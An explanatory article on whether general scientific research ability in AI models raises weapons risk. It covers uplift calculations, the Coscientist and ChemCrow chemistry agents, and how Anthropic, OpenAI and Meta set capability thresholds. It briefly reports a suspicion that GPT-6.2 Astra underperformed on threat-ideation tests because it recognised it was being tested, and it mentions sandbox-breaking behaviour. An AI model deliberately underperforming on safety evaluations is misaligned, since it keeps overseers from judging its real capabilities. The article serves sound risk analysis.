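# General scientific research ability in AI models as a risk factor across weapons domains

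## What research ability is and how it enters a weapons project

General scientific research ability is skill at forming hypotheses, designing experiments, reviewing literature and adapting laboratory procedures in any scientific field. AI models have gained a good deal of this skill since 2023, and engineers now connect them to databases, software and laboratory robots so that they can plan experiments and sometimes run them. The same skills that help in the search for a new drug also help with weapons-relevant science, meaning the parts of biology, chemistry, nuclear science and computer security that a weapon or attack would draw on. Some researchers and policymakers think developers should measure research ability and treat it as a danger in its own right, while others think it matters only alongside the particular knowledge, materials and practical skill that a given weapon demands.

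Research ability is distinct from stored knowledge, the facts a model has absorbed in training and can recall without looking them up. A chemistry student who has memorised a textbook has stored knowledge, but she may not be able to work out why a reaction failed.

### Four skills

Hypothesis generation means proposing explanations or relationships that an experiment could check. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that does this for baker's yeast. According to *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, in The Brighter Side of News, they assembled about 60,000 structured relationships about yeast, used a logic program to search them for patterns, and combined the patterns with chemical measurements of the cells to get 1,933 candidate hypotheses. Later experiments found several little-explored interactions, such as a compound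 that partly protects yeast from acid stress. The system's language model was used only after the hypotheses had been generated, when it helped design the tests and translated them into instructions for the robots, so a system can have a research skill that its language model did not supply.

Experimental design is the choice of what to test and how. A useful experiment would give different results depending on which hypothesis is true. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, an early robot that applied this principle to study what yeast genes do. Adam represented rival hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics, and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results.

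Literature review sometimes produces discoveries. King recounts how Don Swanson, in 1986, linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, through evidence on blood viscosity. No publication had connected the two directly, but the hypothesis was implicit in papers that nobody had read together. Machines can read far more papers than a person can. *Speak to a Protein* mentions a system named Kosmos that reads thousands in a single task.

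A protocol is the written step-by-step procedure for a laboratory experiment, and protocol adaptation means changing a published one so that it works for a new aim, material or laboratory. A month-long project by Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one required similar changes, though to the project's own protocol rather than a published one. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, the AI system planned 384 robot-run experiments in search of a new reaction, but an expected step failed. Chemists found that two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had noticed beforehand. They worked with the AI to replace one of the two and adjust other conditions, and 37 of the next 96 attempts worked.

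King distinguishes three kinds of system that offer these skills. A scientific assistant helps a person with tasks such as literature search, an agentic system plans and carries out many steps of computer-based research, and a self-driving laboratory selects, runs and analyses physical experiments within a defined field. Someone using an assistant must still do all the bench work, while a self-driving laboratory does some of it, but only for people who have access to one.

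### Dual use, uplift and who gains

Science is dual-use when the same finding, tool or skill can serve harmless and harmful ends. All four research skills are dual-use almost by definition, since a skill like designing an experiment to separate two explanations is not tied to a particular purpose. That alone is little evidence of danger. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offered a more practical test in 2026. Its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm.

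Uplift, the usual measure of that weakening, is how much better a person does with an AI model than with the other resources they already have. If a textbook would have answered the question equally well, uplift is near zero, however alarming the model's answer looks. Early sceptics of AI-enabled biological risk argued that chatbots offered little more than a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, disputes this in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He sees a stark difference between typing a question to get a synthesis and searching for the pieces oneself, probably without success.

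CSIS describes each actor's baseline as a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as expertise, money, equipment or staff. A model can add missing rungs, and a harmful outcome becomes feasible when the ladder reaches a certain height. The same model therefore adds different amounts of risk for a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation and a state.

Most of the argument concerns novices and experts. A novice lacks training in the relevant science and could gain at almost every point where advice helps. An expert already knows the basics, so a model has to be good at hard problems before it adds much. Novices attract the most attention because, as Transformer observes, people with a motive for mass killing rarely have the skills, and skilled people rarely have the motive. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences,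 yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that capable models will close this gap by supplying intelligence to malicious people of average ability. He adds that experts might also cause destruction on a larger scale than before. Several developers strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

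Threats also differ in how much new science they require. Reproducing a known threat, meaning a weapon or agent that already exists, mostly takes literature review and protocol adaptation, because others have done it before and partly written it up. A novel threat has no protocol to copy, so the project depends far more on forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them. In biology it may also need specialised design tools, which Transformer distinguishes from ordinary chatbots, though researchers expect AI agents to operate such tools for users before long.

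A harmless 2026 experiment on viruses that infect bacteria gives some idea of how much effort it takes to create a new virus. According to CSIS, researchers used specially tuned models to generate thousands of candidate genomes, made and tested nearly 300, and recovered 16 working viruses. The work also needed expert scientists and extensive laboratory screening. CSIS concludes that a malicious novice is unlikely to manage anything comparable soon, but that a well-resourced laboratory or a skilled insider may gain from it.

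### A weapons project as a chain

A weapons project generally involves choosing an aim, finding information, making a plan, obtaining materials, carrying out the plan, testing the result and delivering it. Failure at any step can stop the project.

Research ability matters more for some steps in this chain than for others. Literature review helps with finding information, and experimental design helps with planning and testing. Hypothesis generation helps when the aim is something new, or when somebody has to guess why a test failed. Protocol adaptation is part of planning, but also of carrying out the work, because written procedures usually need changes in a different laboratory. Obtaining materials depends mostly on money, access and the controls that suppliers and governments impose. Delivery depends largely on organisation, and a failure there can waste all the earlier work. The Aum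 Shinrikyo cult produced a nerve agent and attacked the Tokyo subway with it in 1995, killing 14 people. According to Transformer, a better-executed release could have killed hundreds.

Research ability covers more of the work in some fields than in others. A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so skill at reasoning and writing code covers a large part of it. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, precision manufacturing and specialised facilities, and CSIS judges that AI cannot give an ordinary user any of these.

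Suppose a project has three planning steps and two hands-on steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each step after succeeding at the earlier ones. The novice's chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. If an AI model raises the chance to 80% for each planning step and doesn't change the hands-on steps, the overall chance rises to 0.8³ × 0.5², or 12.8%.

Now suppose one hands-on step is far harder, with only a 5% chance of success. The same model raises the same novice's overall chance of success from 0.31% to 1.28%. The ratio is again about four, since it depends only on the steps that the model changes, and (0.8 ÷ 0.5)³ is 4.1. The absolute risk is a tenth of what it was in the previous example.

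| Person and project | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, both hands-on steps at 50% | 3.1% | 12.8% | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| Novice, one hands-on step at 5% | 0.31% | 1.28% | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| Expert, planning steps rise from 90% to 95%, hands-on steps at 50% | 18.2% | 21.4% | 1.2 | 3.2 |

This is why people can agree on the gain and disagree on the danger. If one analyst reports that a model makes novices four times as likely to succeed and another reports that it adds less than one percentage point, both may be describing the same model correctly. The expert in the last row was already more likely to succeed than the novice who faces a hard bench step. The model raises her chance only slightly in relative terms, but by more percentage points than it raises the novice's.

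The example allows only one attempt, which is a strong assumption. If the novice can repeat the 5% step ten times, and each try is independent, the chance that at least one works is about 40%, and the total with the model rises back to roughly 10%. Assuming independence is probably too generous, though, because a person who lacks tacit knowledge (practical skill learned by doing and hard to put into words) tends to fail for the same reason each time. If a model can diagnose those failures from a description, research ability also raises the odds of success at the hands-on steps, and the example's neat division between planning and bench work no longer holds.

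### The chemistry agents of 2023

The present concern developed around two chemistry systems that research teams built in 2023 on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, Coscientist, which was built at Carnegie Mellon University. Its planning module could search the web, run code, read technical documentation and send instructions to laboratory equipment. The team demonstrated it on six tasks, from planning syntheses of common compounds to improving reaction yields using earlier results. In the most demanding task, Coscientist looked up two standard reactions for joining carbon-based molecules, chose the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the program for a liquid-handling robot. It then used the robot's manual to correct an error in the program. People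 moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions, and the reactions gave the intended products.

The team deliberately included a piece of equipment released after GPT-4's training data ended. The model could not have memorised how to operate it and had to learn from the documentation, so this part of the set-up helps distinguish research ability from stored knowledge.

*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), an earlier version of the same group's work, called for guardrails against misuse and for specialists to review and approve potentially sensitive experiments. It also cautioned that the system recognised known harmful compounds better than new ones. When the final paper appeared, the group withheld the full data, code and prompts pending US regulation of AI in science.

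ChemCrow, the other system, gave GPT-4 access to 18 specialist chemistry tools and a robotic synthesis platform at IBM. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) report in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* that it planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three known catalysts. When the platform rejected a procedure, for instance because it called for too little solvent, ChemCrow revised the procedure until the platform accepted it, which is a modest form of protocol adaptation. Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers overall to those of GPT-4 alone, but they rated the quality of reasoning about equally, and GPT-4 did better on some easy tasks that it could answer largely from memory.

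The ChemCrow team was much less worried about misuse than the Coscientist team. Bran and colleagues worried about faulty reasoning and about accidents when untrained people follow a model's advice. But they considered the risks similar to those of using the individual tools separately, so they saw no immediate need for extensive countermeasures. This argument assumes that ChemCrow adds little to what its users could already do. That holds for a chemist who could have operated the tools anyway, but less so for non-experts, because the team itself says ChemCrow lowers the barrier to entry for them.

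Research agents have since advanced. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) writes that they generate hypotheses, propose experiments and analyse datasets, and that laboratories have confirmed findings from several of them. Evidence for the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal. In chemistry, Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that the new reaction in the Google project took 31 days from conception to validation. This is the company's own figure, and human chemists found the decisive fault during the work.

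### Four views

There are four competing views on how to handle this risk. The first is that research ability contributes to every weapons domain, so developers should measure it directly and tighten safeguards when it passes a set level. The second is that developers should tie thresholds to particular weapons, because danger can be measured only when a test specifies the weapon, the person and the obstacle that the model removes. The third is that hands-on skill and materials are the real limit, and that better planning will probably add little while those are scarce. The fourth is that general research ability should stay widely available, while developers restrict hazardous knowledge and give the most sensitive help only to users they have vetted.

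## The case for a threshold on research ability itself

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or limits on release. Developers usually tie thresholds to a kind of weapon or attack. The argument for tying one to research ability instead has three premises: research skill is an input to every weapons-relevant science, lists of known hazards miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and tests for a single domain tend to arrive after models already have the ability being tested. If all three are true, a developer that relies on domain tests will act late in the domains on its list and won't act at all in the others.

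The conclusion also depends on two unstated premises, that research ability can be measured and that the measure will rise before the domain tests detect anything.

### A common input and slow tests

Current models offer some evidence that research skill carries over between fields. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says that its model Claude Fable 5.2 completed, largely on its own, a calculation about black holes that had been too laborious for physicists. Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in a company test. The two tasks have little in common, but Anthropic may have trained the model for each separately, so the results don't prove that both rely on a single skill. Whether research skill carries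 over also matters less for nuclear weapons, where the main obstacles are materials and facilities.

There is better evidence that domain tests come late. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said that its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly. The company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but they didn't show that the risk was high either. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the evidence remained ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. If a study takes nine months and a developer releases a stronger model every three months, the results describe a model three generations old. A test of general research ability would avoid this problem only if it were quick, which it wouldn't be if it required real experiments.

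### Dangers nobody has listed

Hazard lists come from history and from what experts can imagine. Testers write questions about known agents and routes. A model that could help someone find a new route might look harmless on all of those questions.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model OpenAI released in November 2026, found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems during a cybersecurity evaluation by the security firm Irregular. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. Nobody could have listed these flaws in advance, but the evaluation still found them, so a test confined to one domain can reveal unforeseen hazards if the model is free to search. The argument from unforeseen hazards is stronger for fields that nobody has thought to test.

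OpenAI has given a similar reason for measuring scientific creativity. In the safety report it published with GPT-6.2, the company describes such creativity as a possible "gateway to threat-relevant avenues of research that are hard to anticipate" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). It therefore ran EUREKA-Bench, an exploratory test of whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. The test is a benign proxy, a harmless task that researchers think needs the same skills as a dangerous one. Proxies are especially useful here because the tester doesn't have to imagine the danger or write it down.

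OpenAI also looked directly for unforeseen dangers. According to the passages Turner quotes, it asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get new threat ideas from GPT-6.2 Astra with short, open-ended prompts. The company kept the details secret because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. The experts judged the model weak at this overall, finding that it struggled to combine known biological concepts into anything creative or new.

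In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi suspects that the model held back because it recognized that it was being tested. OpenAI saw more signs of such awareness in this model than in the previous Astra, so the experts' verdict may understate what it can do. But Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.2 are consistent with that verdict. In the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic rates the model highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and prone to overrating small variations on existing work.

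If both findings are right, originality is lagging behind the other research skills, and the argument from unforeseen hazards mostly concerns originality. A model could then cross a single threshold on research ability because it had become excellent at reading papers.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic comes closest to writing the argument into a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. Its policy has included a threshold called "Automated R&D in key domains" since version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, applies the threshold to AI systems that could take over all the work of a large, leading research team or "dramatically accelerate" it. The threshold is limited to fields where rapid advances might endanger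 international security or abruptly upset the balance of power between states. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

This is a very high bar. A novice could gain a great deal from a model that falls well short of replacing a leading research team.

The name is also much broader than the testing. Before version 3.0, the policy's research thresholds covered only AI research, and Anthropic says that is still all it will evaluate for now. Its reasons are that AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems, that it is easier to assess than other fields, and that faster AI progress could by itself make the other threats in the policy develop very quickly.

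The test in version 3.0 was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. It reworded the test in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

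Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power for AI grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only 3-fold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in that year. Better research would have to supply all of that improvement, which equals three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so even a model that made every researcher twice as productive could fall short.

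Anthropic has also raised the threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared progress with the rate the company would expect if AI contributed little to the research. By version 3.4, progress also had to be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. In version 3.1 it was enough that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but by version 3.4 this had to seem likely.

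So far this kind of measure has not given early warning of weapons risk. Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, about 18 months before it declared the research threshold met on 10 November 2026. Similarly, OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, while none of them reached High in AI self-improvement, its category for skill at AI research. Someone who favours a general threshold could fairly reply that the companies set these thresholds at different levels, and that a lower research threshold would have been reached first. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible.

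The November announcement shows how much judgement such a threshold involves. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended share prospectus in which Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated one day earlier, the company had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

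thezvi thinks that Mythos 5.2 had already crossed the line. The post cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9. The figure refers to a later internal model, but thezvi considers the two close in capability, and with a threshold of 2 it would be hard to rule out a crossing. In the prospectus Anthropic also concedes that it has in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. General thresholds can be late too.

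### What the two companies restrict

Anthropic recommends that any developer at the research threshold make a strong case for three claims. The first is that using or stealing the model would not make users, even those backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the same is true of malicious employees, including the chief executive. The third is that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

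The company does not promise to meet all of this alone. Its own plan is to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of AI development, check how its models behave, try harder to break its own safeguards, and publish risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. It commits to delay in one case, when it has a model past the threshold, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then hold back development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

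Both companies set limits by domain, as their November 2026 releases illustrate, and neither restricts a model for general science skill alone. The ratings and rules for GPT-6.2 Astra in the table come from Infobae and from the passages of OpenAI's system card that thezvi quotes. The information about the blocks on Fable comes from Help Net Security.

| Ability | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
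|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Rated Critical; stricter refusals by default, fewer for approved users | Fable blocks high-risk tasks; organisations can apply for Mythos |
| Biology | Rated High; limits on the highest-risk help | Fable blocks most biology research tasks; organisations can apply for Mythos |
| AI research | Rated High; more monitoring and containment, still on general sale | Threshold judged not met, with uncertainty |
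| Science in general | No rating; OpenAI promotes the model to scientists | No rating and no general block |

Fable's limits on biology block a good deal of harmless research. But Anthropic ties its biological safeguards to what a model could contribute to chemical and biological weapons, and Fable can still be used for research on black holes. OpenAI's self-improvement category is as narrow as Anthropic's research threshold. According to thezvi, the tests for this category include debugging failed AI experiments, writing faster code for AI chips and shortening the training of a small language model.

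### Would it catch every good model?

The strongest objection is that skill at science is what developers are trying to build. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the best model in the world for scientists and reports record scores on two science benchmarks. A threshold low enough to give early warning would apply to every leading model, and nearly all the people it affected would be doing legitimate work. Raising the threshold to spare them might delay the warning until after the domain tests had already given one.

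Supporters can reply that a trigger may call for scrutiny rather than a ban. A developer whose model crossed the threshold could have to test fields it had not considered, bring in outside reviewers or monitor use more closely, while scientists kept their access. OpenAI already treats AI research skill in roughly this way. It rated Astra High and then put it on sale with extra monitoring. Anthropic's newer policy moves in the same direction by allowing more flexible responses. Under its older policy, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it, the company would stop training once a threshold was crossed unless it could be certain the AI would be safe.

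The reply answers the worry about lost access, but it makes the threshold less useful. If every leading model crosses it, it no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, and the scrutiny becomes a routine part of every release. Supporters could accept that, because a developer that routinely searches for unlisted dangers still does more than one that tests only the domains on its list. It is harder to say what should happen after the search. If the developer finds a specific danger, it can write an ordinary domain threshold for it, but if it finds nothing, it has little basis for holding the model back, however capable the model is. Flexible scrutiny also depends on trusting the developer to act on what it learns, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls Anthropic's new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

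## The case for thresholds tied to particular weapons

Supporters of thresholds tied to particular weapons think that before a developer limits anyone's access to its model, it should be able to say who might cause harm, by what route, and what the model would add. A developer that finds a specific danger can give these details, but a score for research ability would not supply any of them.

Supporters of weapon-specific thresholds argue that the main obstacle differs between fields. The same gain in skill may remove the main obstacle to a cyberattack but leave a nuclear project just as short of fissile material, so a tester has to know which obstacle the model removes.

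Safeguards need the same detail. Engineers building a filter for a model's conversations have to decide what it should block, and "experimental design" is too broad a category because most scientists do it every week. Even research on toxins can have medical uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A filter tied to a particular weapon therefore works best against people who ask about the weapon in recognisable terms, which novices are probably more likely to do than experts.

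A company or regulator that restricts a useful product also has to give reasons that other people can examine. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the fullest version of this argument. Meta begins with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and works back to "threat scenarios", the causal routes by which someone could bring them about. It then identifies the capabilities that would make a model useful on each route, and tests for them. Meta says it starts from outcomes because they stay much the same while model capabilities keep changing.

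Meta includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria. Testers must be able to simulate a plausible route to it, and the harm must be devastating and large in scale. The outcome must be impossible to achieve with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, and the damage must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. General research ability would fail the first criterion, since it is not an outcome and has no single route to harm.

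### Capabilities and outcomes

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) compares ways of setting thresholds for biology. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A capability-based threshold is defined by an ability relevant to a threat, while an outcome-based one is defined by how much the model would help someone carry out a specific threat scenario. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk itself, but are only a proxy for it. Outcomes connect the model to actual harm, but the Forum cautions that comprehensive, realistic scenarios are hard to define and evaluate. Developers could also set a limit on computing power, which is simple to measure but a poor guide to risk, or on the estimated probability of harm, which is the most direct measure but the hardest to apply reliably.

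Most companies' biological thresholds combine capability and outcome, because they depend on whether a model can help a certain kind of person make a certain kind of weapon. In May 2025 the Forum found that all six members' frameworks contained a version of the same threshold, which a model meets if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats.

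Naming the outcome still leaves a lot to judgement. The frameworks require the model's help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the companies have not agreed on what those words mean. There is also no standard figure for how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) cites the British government's risk register, which sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage.

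Developers also have to choose a baseline. OpenAI's novice threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools available now, including other open models. The Forum warns that a moving baseline allows "risk creep". Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 10% relative to the best model already available, and no developer considers that increase significant. After ten models the chance is about 2.6 times what it was (1.1¹⁰), yet no model has crossed a threshold. A fixed baseline would reveal the increase, but the Forum notes that it could hold back a careful developer while rivals release similar models with weaker safeguards.

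Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies a moving baseline. Meta compared its coding model with three other open models, found that it did no better on chemical and biological tests, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk.

### Who gets help, and with what

Developers define their chemical and biological thresholds mainly by whether the model helps a novice or an expert and whether the threat is known or novel. Three companies' thresholds fit into a grid with these two distinctions as its axes.

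| Person helped | Known threat | Novel threat |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | OpenAI High; Anthropic CB-1; Meta CB 1 | None |
| Expert | Meta CB 2 | OpenAI Critical; Anthropic CB-2; Meta CB 3 |

The Frontier Model Forum recorded OpenAI's wording as of May 2025. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them make "known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI counts people with basic technical training in a relevant field as novices. A model reaches Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, once someone connects it to the right equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention". The second route to Critical doesn't fit the grid, because the model isn't helping a person of any particular skill. But it partly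 covers the empty corner, since a novice with the equipment could presumably use such a system too.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the CB-1 threshold covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The CB-2 threshold covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic regards as the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind. A well-resourced team must be able to use the model for the whole project, from design to deployment, in place of "one of a small number of world-leading specialists" whom it would otherwise have needed to recruit. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars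 and recent PhDs from leading universities, and by a small number of specialists it means something like hundreds.

Meta uses similar labels with different meanings. Its CB 1 is the spread of "known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons" to "low and moderate skill actors". CB 2 is the spread of high-impact weapons "with capabilities equivalent to known agents" to high-skilled actors. CB 3 is the development of "high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities" by high-skilled actors. Anthropic's CB-2 therefore corresponds to Meta's CB 3.

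The companies disagree about whether helping novices with known weapons is worse than helping experts with novel ones. OpenAI ranks expert help with a novel threat above novice help with a known one. Meta lists outcomes without ranking them, and rates a model High if its deployment "could substantially contribute" to any of them. In May 2025, Microsoft's top rating, Critical, covered both models that significantly lowered the barriers for low-skilled actors seeking known weapons and models that helped experts develop highly dangerous novel ones. Each approach is defensible, because helping novices adds potential attackers, while helping experts may make the worst attack worse.

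### Anthropic's revision of May 2026

Until May 2026, Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold covered systems that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The weapons had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of "past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on 26 May, introduced the current test of whether a system could replace a rare specialist. It also lowered the damage requirement to harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

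Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 called the change a clarification of what the company had always meant. It added that the company's arguments for why earlier models fell short of the old threshold would also work for the new one.

*Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects that description. It calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and accuses Anthropic of weakening its policy by assuming that scarce expertise is the only bottleneck that counts. "Strictly" is an overstatement, because a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 now qualifies and previously did not. But the criticism is right about the help a model must give to meet the threshold. A model might save an expert team years of work on a dozen lesser problems without ever replacing a leading specialist.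 The old wording could have covered that, but the new wording probably doesn't. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, another LessWrong post, questions whether Anthropic should have skipped new evaluations after rewriting the threshold.

Critics could make these objections because both versions named a person, a weapon and a level of damage. But Anthropic still decides which bottleneck matters, however precise the wording is.

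### Research ability under other names

None of these thresholds mentions general research ability, but the ones for novel threats largely describe it. Anthropic's CB-2 includes designing the weapon and verifying that the design works, which means forming and testing hypotheses. It also includes formulation and dissemination, which probably depend more on engineering know-how. The two automated tests Anthropic lists under CB-2 for Opus 4.8 are research problems with peaceful uses. One involves modelling and designing RNA sequences, and the other predicting properties of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Anthropic is using benign proxies, much as OpenAI does with EUREKA-Bench, although CB-2 is tied to a weapon.

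Helping a novice with a known threat depends more on access to know-how. Meta's listed capabilities for CB 1 include graduate-level knowledge and the ability to summarise technical information for non-experts. For CB 3, Meta lists doctoral-level knowledge and the ability to design and carry out work with specialised biological design tools. Helping experts does not always require research ability, however. One of Meta's two scenarios for CB 2 is a skilled group obtaining a known agent and scaling up production, and for that Meta lists only specialist knowledge.

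The tests for the novice and expert thresholds overlap more than the definitions do. For the Code World Model, Meta assessed its novice and expert outcomes with the same two groups of tests, one covering knowledge, including tacit knowledge, and the other covering the design and troubleshooting of experiments and protocols. The Frontier Model Forum also includes research skills among the signs that a model may have crossed the novice threshold. These skills include generating highly plausible hypotheses, predicting the results of unpublished experiments and running research cycles independently. A model with those skills could surely help a novice, but a much weaker one might help enough by explaining a written procedure and suggesting why it failed.

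Novel threats are becoming the important case. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not the higher level, and OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology rather than Critical. Each model's next biological threshold is therefore the one that depends most on research skill, so even people who want to tie thresholds to particular weapons need a good way to measure that skill.

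Safeguards at that level also have to cover more of ordinary science. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to "an expanded set of potential use cases". It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and advise policymakers on early detection and response. Policymakers could do little with a warning that a model had become good at science in general.

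### Experts, secrecy and time

The main objection to this approach is that every domain needs its own specialists, secret tests and enough time to develop them. Meta holds workshops with outside experts to find threat scenarios, and says that for certain catastrophic risks these must include government officials. It doesn't publish the full steps of its scenarios or the capabilities they require, and some of its biological tests are private. Outsiders therefore have to trust Meta that the scenarios are realistic, which weakens the claim that these thresholds are easier to defend in public. New tests may also lag behind the models, as Anthropic's long laboratory trial did. Meta acknowledges that there may always be "unknown unknowns" and that it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario.

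Defenders of these thresholds can reply that the list of domains is short. By June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum saw a consensus emerging on three: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Developers don't need a panel for every science, and they can share the work of studying these three domains with universities and independent researchers.

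Meta can also add outcomes to its list. It runs exercises to work out whether models with new capabilities pose new risks, and designs tests for any outcomes it adds. Its Critical rating also extends to novel catastrophic risks that Meta can't mitigate in the planned deployment and whose likelihood or severity it "cannot adequately characterize or bound". This covers some of the unlisted dangers that worry supporters of a general threshold, but only by relaxing the rule that a threshold must name an outcome.

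A developer can use cheap general measures to decide when to run expensive specific ones. Meta says it would typically test a model for cyber risk once its coding reached a certain standard, and it brings in people to probe for chemical and biological dangers once a model does well enough on relevant capabilities. A measure of research ability could trigger specific tests in more fields. The two camps might well agree on that, but they would still disagree over whether a high score should ever restrict a model's release before a specific test has found a danger.

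## The case that hands-on skill and materials are the real limit

Several scholars of past weapons programmes doubt that a good enough answer from a model brings a weapon closer, as both kinds of threshold assume. In their account, programmes mostly fail because staff cannot get a procedure to work, lack materials or equipment, or have managers who get in their way. A model that reasons better leaves most of those problems in place, so restricting it would prevent very few attacks while inconveniencing many scientists.

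The argument applies least to cyberattacks and most clearly to nuclear weapons, which require fissile material and specialised facilities. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, also lists money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

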